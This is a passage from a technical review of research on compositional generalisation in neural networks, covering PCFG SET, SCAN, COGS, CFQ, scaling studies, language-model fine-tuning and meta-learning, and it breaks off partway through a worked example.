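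The networks might also have failed by stopping too early, since each network determines when its output ends. In that case the wrong answers would be fragments of the right ones. This was true of 22% of the recurrent network's errors, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's, so stopping early was not the main problem.

Vegner and colleagues rate this test as harder than the systematicity test. They think it requires at least quasi-systematicity, and perhaps strong systematicity in some cases, because a longer input inevitably puts some word in a position it did not occupy in training.

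### Substitutivity: artificial synonyms

If the meaning of a whole depends only on its structure and the meanings of its parts, replacing a word with a synonym should not change the meaning of the whole. Natural languages have exceptions. Two sentences X and Y may mean the same, yet "Peter thinks that X" can be true while "Peter thinks that Y" is false. PCFG SET has no such exceptions, so a model would be right to give the same output whenever one synonym replaces another.

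Hupkes and colleagues gave four functions a second name, such as "swap_syn" for "swap". In the easier version of the test, they replaced half of the occurrences of each original name with the new one. The transformer and the convolutional network gave the same answer for both names almost every time, and even the recurrent network did so in 80% of cases.

In the harder version, the new name occurred in only 0.1% of the training examples, and always in instructions with no other function, much as "jump" appeared only as a bare command in one SCAN split. The transformer's consistency fell only to 0.90, while that of the other two networks fell to about 0.60.

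A network can be highly consistent without treating two names as synonyms, because it may have learned each name separately and got both answers right. Mistakes are more informative, since a network that treats the names as interchangeable should make the same mistake with both. When at least one of the two answers was wrong, the answers matched in only 14% of cases for the recurrent network, 9% for the convolutional network and 34% for the transformer. The transformer's consistency score of 0.90 therefore mostly reflects how well it learned a new word from a few simple examples.

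The word vectors show a similar pattern. In the easier version, the average distance between the transformer's vectors for a function and its synonym was 0.08, compared with 0.78 between different functions. In the harder version, the distance between synonyms was 0.37, so the transformer represented them as similar but not as the same word.

### Localism: computing the answer in steps

Replacing (2 + 3) with 5 in 14 − (2 + 3) does not change the answer, because the rest of the calculation uses only the value of the expression in brackets. This is an example of local composition, in which the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and how they are joined. Under global composition, the meaning of a part can also depend on the larger expression around it.

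PCFG SET is entirely local, so a network that follows its rules should give the same answer when it solves an instruction in one go as when it solves it in steps. To solve "echo append C , prepend B , A" in steps, Hupkes and colleagues had the network do the following:

1. Compute "prepend B , A", which should give A B.
2. Compute "append C , A B", which should give C A B.
3. Compute "echo C A B", which should give C A B B.

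Each step used the network's own previous output, even if it was wrong. The final string matched the network's answer to the whole instruction in 46% of cases for the recurrent network, 59% for the convolutional network and 54% for the transformer. The convolutional network did best, as Hupkes and colleagues expected, because its basic operations cover only a few neighbouring words.

They then went through 300 instructions on which a network had made a mistake during the step-by-step calculation. The most common mistakes involved strings of more than five symbols, the maximum in the training instructions. For example, a network could solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E". The correct output is E E D C B A in both cases, so the network was able to produce it. Hupkes and colleagues infer that the network applies a combined representation of the two functions to the string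 at once, rather than applying "echo" first and then "reverse". This agrees with their suspicion from the systematicity test that networks learn some pairs as units.

Hupkes and colleagues also tested how generally the networks had learned single functions by applying each function to longer and longer strings. All three networks were nearly perfect up to five symbols. The recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero at six. The transformer got some answers right up to nine symbols, and the convolutional network still got a few right at twelve or thirteen, except on "reverse", where it almost always failed at six. The recurrent network may therefore have learned a separate procedure for each length instead of a general version of the function.

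These results make the localism scores hard to interpret, because the scores depend both on whether the network composes locally and on whether it can read strings longer than those it was trained on. Suppose a network applies "echo" and then "reverse" internally, passing a vector from one operation to the next. It could still fail on "reverse A B C D E E", because six symbols in a row never appeared in a training input. The step-by-step method would then produce a different answer, and the network would look less local than it is.

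### Overgeneralisation: exceptions to the rules

Children who say "goed" have learned a rule for the past tense, since they are unlikely to have heard the word from adults. Hupkes and colleagues looked for the same kind of error in networks. They chose four pairs of functions and changed the correct answer for instructions that contained them. For instance, "echo remove_first A , B C" would normally give B C C, but the training data gave A B C. In the main experiment, the number of exceptions for each pair was 0.1% of the occurrences of its rarer function.

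They then measured how often the networks gave the rule-based answer even though the training data contradicted it. At the peak, the transformer did so for 88% of the exceptions, the convolutional network for 79% and the recurrent network for 68%. The transformer and the convolutional network later switched to the answers in the training data. The recurrent network also stopped applying the rule to the exceptions, but it often produced strings that fitted neither the rule nor the exception.

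Overgeneralisation depended strongly on how common the exceptions were. At 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised. At 0.01%, the recurrent network and the transformer never learned the exceptions, and the convolutional network learned only some of them.

The peak scores are also relevant to systematicity. The training data contained no example of the normal meaning of "reverse echo" or the other three pairs, so a network that gave the rule-based answer had composed two functions without seeing a correct example of that pair. This does not fit well with the idea that networks learn pairs as units. The scores are only loosely comparable with those from the systematicity test, because the pairs were different and each peak score is the highest reached during training. Networks may learn single functions first and develop units for pairs later, but Hupkes and colleagues did not test this.

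### How much the scores depended on training

Hupkes and colleagues warned against reading their results as general claims about recurrent networks, convolutional networks or transformers. They ran each experiment only three times and took their hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate) from earlier work on similar data without searching for better ones. Small changes to these settings can make a large difference to the results.

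This warning turned out to be justified. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, repeated the systematicity and productivity tests with transformers and changed only basic features of their design and training:

| Transformer | Productivity | Systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| Hupkes and colleagues, 25 epochs | 50% | 72% |
| About 237 epochs | 65% | 87% |
| The same, with shared weights | 78% | 93% |
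| The same, with shared weights and relative positions | 85% | 96% |

Sharing weights means that every layer of the network uses the same ones. Csordás and colleagues argue that this could help a transformer apply functions in a new order. If an ordinary transformer applies the first function in one layer and the second in the next, each layer learns only the functions it needed at that stage in training, so the network cannot reorder them. With shared weights, any layer can apply any function the network has learned.

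The other change is to how the network represents word order. A standard transformer adds a vector to each word that marks its absolute position, such as 60th in the sequence. If the training data contained only shorter sequences, the network was not trained on that position. Relative positions instead record how far apart two words are, and even short training sequences contain words that are three words apart.

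Csordás and colleagues attribute the rise from 50% to 65% on productivity simply to longer training, but their figures suggest that the size of the position vectors also mattered. A transformer adds position vectors to word vectors, so their relative size affects what it learns. With the scaling that Hupkes and colleagues had used, the new transformers averaged only 47% after the longer training, and the runs varied widely. The 65% came from a version with smaller position vectors.

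On ordinary validation data, these two versions scored 92% and 96%, a much smaller difference. Choosing a network by its ordinary validation score, as Hupkes and colleagues did, is therefore a poor way to find one that generalises to new combinations. PCFG SET has no separate validation data for the harder tests, so researchers trying to improve scores on those tests have to compare designs on the test data, and may choose one that happens to suit that data. This could inflate the 85% a little, but is unlikely to explain a gain of 35 percentage points.

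The low scores of 2019 were therefore partly due to the training method. A transformer scored 96% on held-out pairs of functions, so it does not have to learn each pair as a unit. Even the best transformer still failed on 15% of longer inputs.

### Teaching a network the intermediate steps

Ruiz, Ainslie and Ontañón (2021), in *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, came closer to solving both tests by changing what the network had to learn. They trained a transformer to apply one function at a time and return the shortened instruction, which then became its next input. For "swap repeat copy A B C", the steps would be:

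1. "swap repeat copy A B C" becomes "swap repeat A B C".
2. "swap repeat A B C" becomes "swap A B C A B C".
3. "swap A B C A B C" becomes C B C A B A.

A small transformer that answered in one go scored 34.2% on productivity and 64.8% on systematicity. Working in steps raised these scores to 45.7% and 82.9%. Adding relative positions and a mechanism for copying symbols from the input raised them further, to 93.3% and 97.8%. Productivity in particular needed both the step-by-step method and the changes to the network.

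The procedure resembles the localism test, which the networks of Hupkes and colleagues often failed, but this transformer had been trained on the intermediate steps, including the longer strings that they produce. Because the training data included every step, the transformer did not have to discover that the task could be divided in this way. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The steps are obvious in PCFG SET, but for a task such as translating English questions into database queries, someone first has to work out a suitable sequence.

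### Later uses of PCFG SET and its tests

Researchers have also used PCFG SET to study how networks work internally. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on the task and searched it for a circuit for each of the ten functions. A circuit is a small part of a network that produces nearly the same output as the whole network on a given task, even when fixed values replace the activity of everything outside it. For the six functions that take one string, each circuit closely matched the full network on its own function, scoring above 0.94 out of 1.

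Some circuits also worked for other functions. Those for "echo", "repeat" and "swap" were good at "copy", which makes sense because each involves copying most or all of the string. Mondorf and colleagues also merged circuits into new ones that accounted for behaviour the originals did not cover. This is evidence about representational systematicity, which none of the five original tests measures directly.

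Other researchers have kept the tests and replaced the task. Wold, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, combined a pretrained language model with a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who supervises whom. The graphs described a fictitious university, so the language model could not know the answers from its earlier training. They rebuilt three of the tests as yes/no questions:

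- For substitutivity, they replaced a name with a description. "Was Paper2 authored by Professor2?" might become "Was Paper2 authored by the supervisor of GraduateStudent5?", where both refer to the same person.
- For productivity, the test questions required the model to follow a different number of links in the graph from the training questions.
- For systematicity, familiar relations such as teaching and supervising appeared in a new order.

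Wold and colleagues found that existing ways of combining language models with graphs performed poorly on unseen lengths and new combinations. The weaknesses that Hupkes and colleagues found in 2019 were therefore not limited to string editing or to networks trained from scratch.

Substitutivity, localism and overgeneralisation have received less attention than systematicity and productivity. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) names PCFG SET as the only benchmark its authors know of that tests all three. By then, however, three of PCFG SET's four creators had applied tests of substitutivity and overgeneralisation to natural language.

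### The tests applied to translation

Hupkes and colleagues had left open how far their results apply to natural language. To find out, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) adapted three of the tests to English-to-Dutch translation in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*. They trained transformers on a full corpus of 69 million sentence pairs, on an eighth of it, or on about one million pairs.

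Accuracy is a poor measure here because a sentence can have many correct translations. Holding out combinations from a natural corpus of this size is also impractical. Dankers and colleagues therefore measured consistency in all the systematicity and substitutivity experiments. If changing one part of a sentence has no bearing on another part, the translation of the other part should stay the same.

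One systematicity experiment joined two sentences with "and" and then changed the first of them. The table shows how often the translation of the second sentence stayed exactly the same:

| Second sentence | Change to the first sentence | Smallest corpus | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, made from a template | One noun | 81% | 92% |
| Simple, made from a template | Whole sentence | 53% | 82% |
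| Taken from natural text | One noun | 58% | 72% |
| Taken from natural text | Whole sentence | 25% | 47% |

The networks were far from local, even on simple sentences that need no context. They became more consistent with more training data, which Dankers and colleagues find unfortunate because composing meanings is supposed to let a learner manage with few examples.

To test substitutivity, they used 20 pairs of British and American words, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant" or "doughnut" and "donut". For networks trained on the full corpus and tested on natural sentences, swapping one word for the other left that word's translation unchanged in 85% of cases, but left the whole sentence's translation unchanged in only 63%. The swap therefore often changed how other words were translated. In one test sentence, a king eats a doughnut, and the networks occasionally translated "doughnut" as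 "donkey".

Idioms served as the exceptions in the overgeneralisation test. The Dutch equivalent of "by heart" is "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head", so a translation that contains "hart", the Dutch for "heart", is probably too literal. As with the exceptions in PCFG SET, the networks applied the general rule for a while and later learned the correct translations. Networks trained on less data still translated more literally at the end of training.

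When Dankers and colleagues put ten random words around each idiom, even the fully trained networks translated nearly all the idioms literally. The networks needed a sensible context to give the idiomatic meaning, so they had not simply stored each idiom as one long word.

Inconsistency in translation is not always a mistake. Dankers and colleagues examined 900 inconsistent pairs of translations by hand. In the systematicity test, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the translations, and 38% were rephrasings in which both versions were equally good or bad. Another 16% reflected ambiguities in the English, and 6% were differences in formatting. Errors made up a larger share of the inconsistencies for networks trained on less data, while networks trained on more data rephrased more often. Dankers and colleagues found no sign that the rephrasings were useful responses to the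 changed context.

A good translator needs both local and global composition. The translation of "the girl" should not depend on what she does later in the sentence, but to translate "dates" in "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the translator has to look at the rest of the sentence. The networks could do both, but were often too global with ordinary phrases and too local with idioms. In PCFG SET, more localism always means a better match with the rules of the language, whereas in English a network also has to learn when those rules do not apply.

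## How networks and language models perform on new combinations

The difficulty of a test depends on how its examples differ from the training data. New examples are not necessarily hard, since almost every long sentence is new to a network. In the first experiments with SCAN, the miniature language of commands and actions, the best accuracy ranged from 1.2% to 99.8% depending on which commands the experimenters held out of training.

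### Four ways to divide SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN from 13 words and a short grammar that yields 20,910 commands. They tried 180 recurrent network designs on each split, training each design five times. The table gives the best design's average accuracy.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
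| Length | The 16,990 that need up to 22 actions | The 3,920 that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, plus all commands with other verbs | "Turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" on its own, plus all commands with other verbs | "Jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

The random split was easy even with little training data. A network trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, still reached about 93% accuracy. Most of the new commands joined two familiar halves with "and" or "after". Even when the training data held only 2% of the commands, it included every half needed for the test, eight times on average.

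On the length split, the networks often stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the best design's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Stopping early therefore explains only part of the failure.

The "turn left" and "jump" splits have the same form, but their scores are very different because of the outputs in the training data. The action for turning left also occurred in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks were trained to produce it in long sequences. The JUMP action occurred only in the answer to the bare command. A learner with a rule for "twice" would not need that extra training. The mistakes on the "turn left" split also suggest that the networks had no such rule. One network answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

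Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training data to check whether the networks had merely inferred that "jump" does not combine with other words. Accuracy on the remaining commands rose gradually, from 38.3% with 8 added commands to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Eight examples are enough to show that "jump" combines like other verbs, so a lack of evidence on that point does not fully explain the networks' errors.

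Other networks of the time did better but still did not generalise systematically. A convolutional network that Baroni describes scored 69.2% on the "jump" split and 56.7% on "around right". Its errors were not confined to particular rules that it had failed to learn. For example, it executed "jump left after walk" correctly but failed on "jump left after run".

High scores on SCAN can also be misleading. Lake and Baroni expected that special copying mechanisms, or special starting vectors for new words, might solve SCAN without helping with other tasks. Every verb in SCAN stands for one action, so a designer could make the network turn "jump twice" into a pattern with two blanks and then fill both by looking up "jump" in a dictionary. Such a network would pass the "jump" split because its designer had separated words from patterns in advance, although the split is meant to test whether the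 network has learned to do this itself.

### Harder splits in COGS and CFQ

Two benchmarks from 2020 use sentences closer to ordinary English. In COGS, by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a network translates sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas. Kim and Linzen held out combinations by grammatical role. For example, a noun like "hedgehog" may occur only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test, much as in Hadley's strong level of systematicity. Other test sentences are more deeply nested than those in training.

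CFQ, by Daniel Keysers and colleagues, consists of questions such as "Who directed Elysium?", which a network has to turn into database queries. Keysers and colleagues chose the splits by calculation. They counted the atoms in each question (the individual words and grammar rules) and the compounds (the ways in which these combine). They then looked for a split in which the atoms are about equally common in training and test, while the compounds differ as much as possible. The measure of this difference is the compound divergence:

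D = 1 − Σ pᵢ^0.1 × qᵢ^0.9

Here pᵢ is the share of compound i among all compounds in the training data, and qᵢ is its share in the test data. D is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common.

Because the exponent on pᵢ is small, D depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training at all than on how often it occurs. Suppose there are only two compounds, and the first makes up 90% of the test data. D is 0.15 if that compound makes up 10% of the training data, but 0.87 if it never occurs in training.

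*-CFQ* (2020) extended the benchmark to test whether more data of the same kind would remove the difficulty. It found that larger training sets kept helping, but compositional generalisation remained a challenge at every size tested.

### New sequences with familiar effects

SCAN, COGS and CFQ all define a new combination by how an expression is built. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue that a combination is only truly new if it also does something new. For example, the function "filter" keeps the vowels in a string, and "mode" returns its most common letter. For "banana", applying them in either order gives "a". For "pepper", applying "filter" first gives "e", but applying "mode" first gives "p", which "filter" then removes. Because the two orders often give the same result, a network that has learned one will get many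 answers right for the other without composing anything.

To measure how much this matters, Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two to six functions. In one data set, the functions were six string operations like those above. In the other, each function replaced every letter with another using a random one-to-one table, so different sequences almost never had the same effect. They trained some transformers, called "direct", only on final answers, and others on every intermediate result as well.

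On ordinary random splits, the direct transformers scored between 70% and 100% in some settings with string operations. They scored 0% at every sequence length with the random tables.

Pruthi and colleagues then grouped all sequences of six string operations by effect, putting two sequences in the same group if they gave the same output for at least 1% of random strings. When no group had members in both training and test, the direct transformers scored 4%. When every test sequence had another member of its group in training, they scored 70%. The 1% threshold is very loose, and keeping such broad groups apart may also remove other useful examples from training. But the result with the random tables, which does not depend on any threshold, supports the same conclusion.

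The standard of Pruthi and colleagues is a problem for some older results. The PCFG SET task of Hupkes and colleagues has a "copy" function that changes nothing, so "swap copy repeat A B" has the same answer as "swap repeat A B". Their systematicity test held out "swap repeat" but not "swap copy repeat", so by that standard the held-out pair may not have been new.

The transformers trained on intermediate results were nearly perfect on new sequences of familiar length, even with the random tables. Networks of this size could therefore learn the functions, but training on final answers alone had not taught them to apply one function after another.

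Even these transformers became less accurate when the functions moved to unfamiliar positions. Pruthi and colleagues measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one position in the sequence, it is the sum over all functions of

P_test × log(P_test / P_train)

where P_test and P_train are the probabilities of finding the function in that position. The term becomes very large if a function is common there in the test but rare in training. As the average over positions increased, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of transformer. A good score from a split with even coverage may therefore not hold up when a function turns up somewhere unusual.

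Pruthi and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (learned weights), to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that contains several programs for the same job. Training on some programs for a job substantially improved its predictions for the others, even when random strings replaced the function names. Training on programs for different jobs barely helped. This fits the results from the small transformers, but the researchers could not control the length or structure of the real programs, so other similarities between them may have contributed.

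### More combinations and larger networks

Networks can learn to generalise to effects absent from their training data if the data contain enough different combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) showed this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* using plain feedforward networks, which have no built-in mechanism for composition.

Their tasks are mathematical functions built from modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θₘ. To create a task, one picks a few modules, gives each a strength z between 0.5 and 1.0, and adds them up. The sum provides the weights of a small network that turns an input x into an output:

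output = Ω × ReLU(Σ zₖ Θₖ x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrix Ω is the same for every task. The network under test receives x and a description of the task and must produce the same output. Picking three of 16 modules, with six possible strengths for each, gives 560 × 216 = 120,960 tasks.

Redhardt and colleagues scored the networks on held-out tasks with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Scores rose with the number of tasks, and the number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 across six ways of describing the task, including an instruction in words (1.00) and a few example inputs and outputs (0.97).

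Larger networks also did better, which is less obvious because they have more capacity to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues explain this by proving that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising requires capacity for exponentially many tasks, so the compositional solution needs relatively fewer units as the family grows. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but the evidence that training finds them comes from the experiments.

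Success also depends on which combinations are in the training data. Every module has to appear, and the modules must not split into groups that are never combined with each other. If modules 1 to 8 combine only with each other, and modules 9 to 16 do the same, the training data contains no example of a module from one group combined with a module from the other.

These results are compatible with the 0% that Pruthi and colleagues found because the tasks differ. Redhardt and colleagues add their modules together, so the order makes no difference, whereas each function in the letter-substitution task needs the result of the one before it. Pruthi and colleagues' direct transformers failed in much the same way with 12 layers as with 3, so a modest increase in size did not solve the problem. Scale can therefore be enough for one kind of composition but not for another.

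In image recognition, the amount of training data and the number of combinations it covers are separate matters. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise two properties of an image, such as shape and colour. Each property had n possible values, giving n² combinations, but the training data contained only k combinations for each value. With ten shapes, ten colours and k = 2, for example, a network trains on 20 of the 100 combinations and has to recognise the other 80.

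Uselis and colleagues found that training on more values and more combinations improved accuracy on new combinations, but training on more images of the same combinations did not. This agrees with Redhardt and colleagues, who had scaled up their data by adding different tasks. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations, which makes the results somewhat optimistic and the failures more convincing.

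Real data sets leave out many combinations. Uselis and colleagues charted which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, and found that most possible pairs were missing. Plausible phrases such as "melted apple" were rare or absent. Pretrained vision models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

### Recurrent networks against transformers

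The transformer performed best of the three networks that Hupkes and colleagues tested, but other architectures sometimes outperform it. In *The Learnability of Model-Theoretic Interpretation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2026) trained 140 small models across seven architectures to infer what must be true if a sentence is true. On the hardest test, recurrent networks with gates significantly outperformed the transformers. A recurrent network without gates did not, so the advantage appears to come from the gates. On easy tests, architectures of similar size performed about equally well.

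Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2025) described the set-up earlier in the project, in slides with the same title. The sentences are about a world with three people, three games, three toys and four places. In the easiest test, the wording is new but the network was trained on another sentence with the same meaning. In the hardest, a person plays with a toy they never played with in the training sentences, so the situation itself is new. The difference between these tests is similar to Pruthi and colleagues' distinction between new sequences and new effects.

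For each event, the score compares its probability in this world, P(a), with its probability given the network's interpretation of the sentence, P(a|z). If the sentence makes the event more likely, the score is

(P(a|z) − P(a)) / (1 − P(a))

so a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5. If the event becomes less likely, the fall is divided by P(a) and the score is negative. For "Charlie beats Heidi", a network might only have learned that somebody wins and somebody loses. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil therefore subtract the score for competing events, such as Heidi winning.

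At the stage the slides describe, each network had about 66,000 parameters, around a hundred-thousandth as many as Llama 3 8B. The comparison is useful evidence that gates can help a small network compose, but it is little evidence of which design is best for a large pretrained model.

### Finding the right actions

A SCAN command specifies which actions to take and in what order, but in many practical problems only the goal is known. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces TranSGrid, a task designed to include this difficulty. A network receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. There are ten types of move, such as shifting a row or rotating a 2 × 2 block, and any series that works counts as correct.

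Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch, each on 30 million examples with solutions of one to nine moves. They tested the models on ordinary held-out problems, which were randomly generated, and on TranSGrid problems, which also contained series of moves that partly cancel each other out, so the intermediate steps are hard to infer from the final board. The largest transformer, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6% of the ordinary problems and 55.3% of the TranSGrid ones.

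The same transformer solved only 15.8% of the hardest TranSGrid problems, which have reference solutions of nine to twelve moves. Most of these solutions are longer than any in training, so the figure reflects the difficulty of both longer solutions and new combinations. The medium problems avoid the added difficulty of length because their solutions have five to eight moves. The transformer solved 54.3% of them, so length alone cannot explain the gap.

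To find the cause, Qi and colleagues made two easier versions of the task. In one, the moves interfered less with each other, and in the other, the input listed all the moves except the last, which made the task more like SCAN. In both versions, the transformers did about as well as on the ordinary test. They could follow a new series of moves much better than they could discover one. This difficulty is partly a limitation in search, which a network could have even if it composed perfectly.

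### Further training of language models

Apart from Llama and the pretrained vision models, the networks described so far learned only from the experimenters' data. Pretrained language models start with far more knowledge, but early results with them were disappointing. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarises a 2022 study by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, who compared models of different sizes on turning sentences into formal queries. When the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further on the task), larger ones did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. When the models instead learned from examples in the prompt, larger ones did better than smaller ones, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

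The training method may be part of the problem. Standard fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting each word of the correct answer, given the correct words before it. But one wrong action makes a whole SCAN answer wrong. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, therefore rewarded models for complete answers. After some ordinary fine-tuning, the model produced eight answers to each question. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The training algorithm then made each answer more or less likely according to

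(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight answers are correct, each of these gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Fu and Liu tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning with this simple reward. The CFQ figures are averages over three splits with maximum compound divergence.

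| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for correct parts and structure, raised Llama's score on the length split to 23.4% but made little difference elsewhere.

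The gains are consistent but small, and seem to come mostly from choosing better among answers the models could already produce. When Fu and Liu had Llama answer each question on the length split ten times, at least one answer was correct for 23.8% of questions after ordinary fine-tuning, and for 23.8% or 24.4% after reinforcement learning, depending on the reward. This is expected from the formula, because if all eight answers to a question are wrong during training, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

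These models scored lower than the best of Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks on both SCAN splits, except that reinforcement learning raised their scores on the length split slightly above the recurrent networks' 20.8%. The comparison favours the recurrent networks, because Lake and Baroni picked the best of 180 designs for each split. But it shows that extensive pretraining does not guarantee success on a simple artificial language. Both language models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what frontier models can do.

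### Why pretrained models are hard to test

Lake and Baroni knew every command their networks had trained on, but nobody can list all the combinations in a large language model's training data. An experimenter who holds out "melted apple" during fine-tuning therefore cannot tell whether the model was trained on it earlier. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. It weakens the evidence from a correct answer much more than the evidence from a wrong one, because earlier training on a combination could explain a model's success but not its failure.

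Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by showing a model all 16 examples of a small task, with none held out, and asking for a program that generates them. Each input is a string of four letters, with two possible letters for each position. Each output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars, in which every letter determines four cells. A good program needs only eight rules, one for each letter. A program that lists the 16 examples is also correct, but it doesn't capture the rules that link letters to cells.

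The score depends on the size of the program's table of rules. Each of the eight rules links one letter to four cells, so the best table has size 8 × 5 = 40. A complete list links four letters to 16 cells in each example and has size 16 × 20 = 320. Every wrong output adds 20 to the size L, and the score is

100 × (320 − L) / 280

A program with the best table and one wrong output thus scores 93.

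In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 96 when each letter determined a row of the grid, 27 when it determined a column and less than 1 when it determined four random cells. The examples contain enough information in every case, but the cells of a row are next to each other in the text, while those of a column are far apart. Models that did not reason before answering scored much lower, and GPT-4o scored 0 in all three conditions.

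A model with a low score may still be able to compose. It may have listed the examples because that was the safest way to write a correct program. Xu and colleagues also gave models eight examples and asked for the outputs of new strings. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got all of these right when letters determined rows, although its programs scored only 65. When letters determined columns, it got 53% right and its programs scored 0. Writing down a rule and using it seem to be different abilities, and the program scores measure only the first.

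Another option is to change problems that a model probably knows. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation.

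Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved an average of 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. Memorisation seems to explain part of the models' drop. Some models could continue a riddle almost word for word from its first 40%, and the better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong.

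The altered riddles show that a familiar form can lead a model to use the wrong method. They are weaker evidence about composition, because they require a plainer reading and not a new combination of parts. Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, which may have made them more likely to give the first answer that came up. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy and usually switched to the literal reading when it should have, so the weakness varied between models.

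### Success on unfamiliar problems

Newer models than these do extremely well on hard problems, such as those in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When that tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By late 2026, the best models solved nearly all of a revised version.

A model that solves nearly all of these problems can handle a wide range of unfamiliar mathematics, which seems to require using known mathematics in new ways. The failures on SCAN did not keep neural networks from advanced reasoning, and the results with small transformers suggest one reason why. Those transformers did far better when they had learned to work in steps, and current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

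But FrontierMath is not a controlled test of compositional generalisation, because its designers did not choose a set of known parts and keep certain combinations of them out of the training data. A correct solution might combine two techniques for the first time, or it might follow a published argument that looks different but amounts to the same calculation, like the two orders of "filter" and "mode". A high score does not show how often each happens.

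An experimenter could test this by defining new operations in the prompt and asking for combinations of them, as Evans proposed doing with a new name. No earlier text could contain those combinations under their new names. The operations would also have to do something new, because a model told that "dax" means "jump" can substitute "jump" and proceed as it would with the familiar word.

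## Training networks to compose through meta-learning

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, built a test in which a few examples define new words and the queries combine them. To prepare a transformer for this test, they trained it on 100,000 small artificial languages, then tested it on a new one. In this approach, called meta-learning, a system trains on many small tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one from a few examples.

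### How one episode works

An episode is one of these small tasks:

1. A program draws a random grammar with four colour words and three function words. The function words repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them.
2. The program uses the grammar to write 14 study examples, each a phrase with its correct sequence of colours, and 10 queries.
3. The transformer receives all the study examples and one query as a single input. It never receives the grammar.
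4. The transformer outputs a sequence of colours, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct sequence more likely.

Each episode has a different grammar, so a word that means red in one episode may mean blue, or "repeat three times", in the next. Memorising meanings therefore doesn't help. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can learn a new language only from the examples in its input.

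A simplified episode, with words and rules invented for illustration, might have these study examples:

- mib → RED
- tol → BLUE
- gar → GREEN
- mib sen → RED RED RED
- tol sen → BLUE BLUE BLUE
- mib pok tol → BLUE RED
- tol pok mib sen → RED RED RED BLUE

The query is "mib pok gar sen". The word "gar" appears only on its own in the examples, so this is its first use with a function word:

1. "Sen" gives the colour of the word before it three times, so "gar sen" is GREEN GREEN GREEN.
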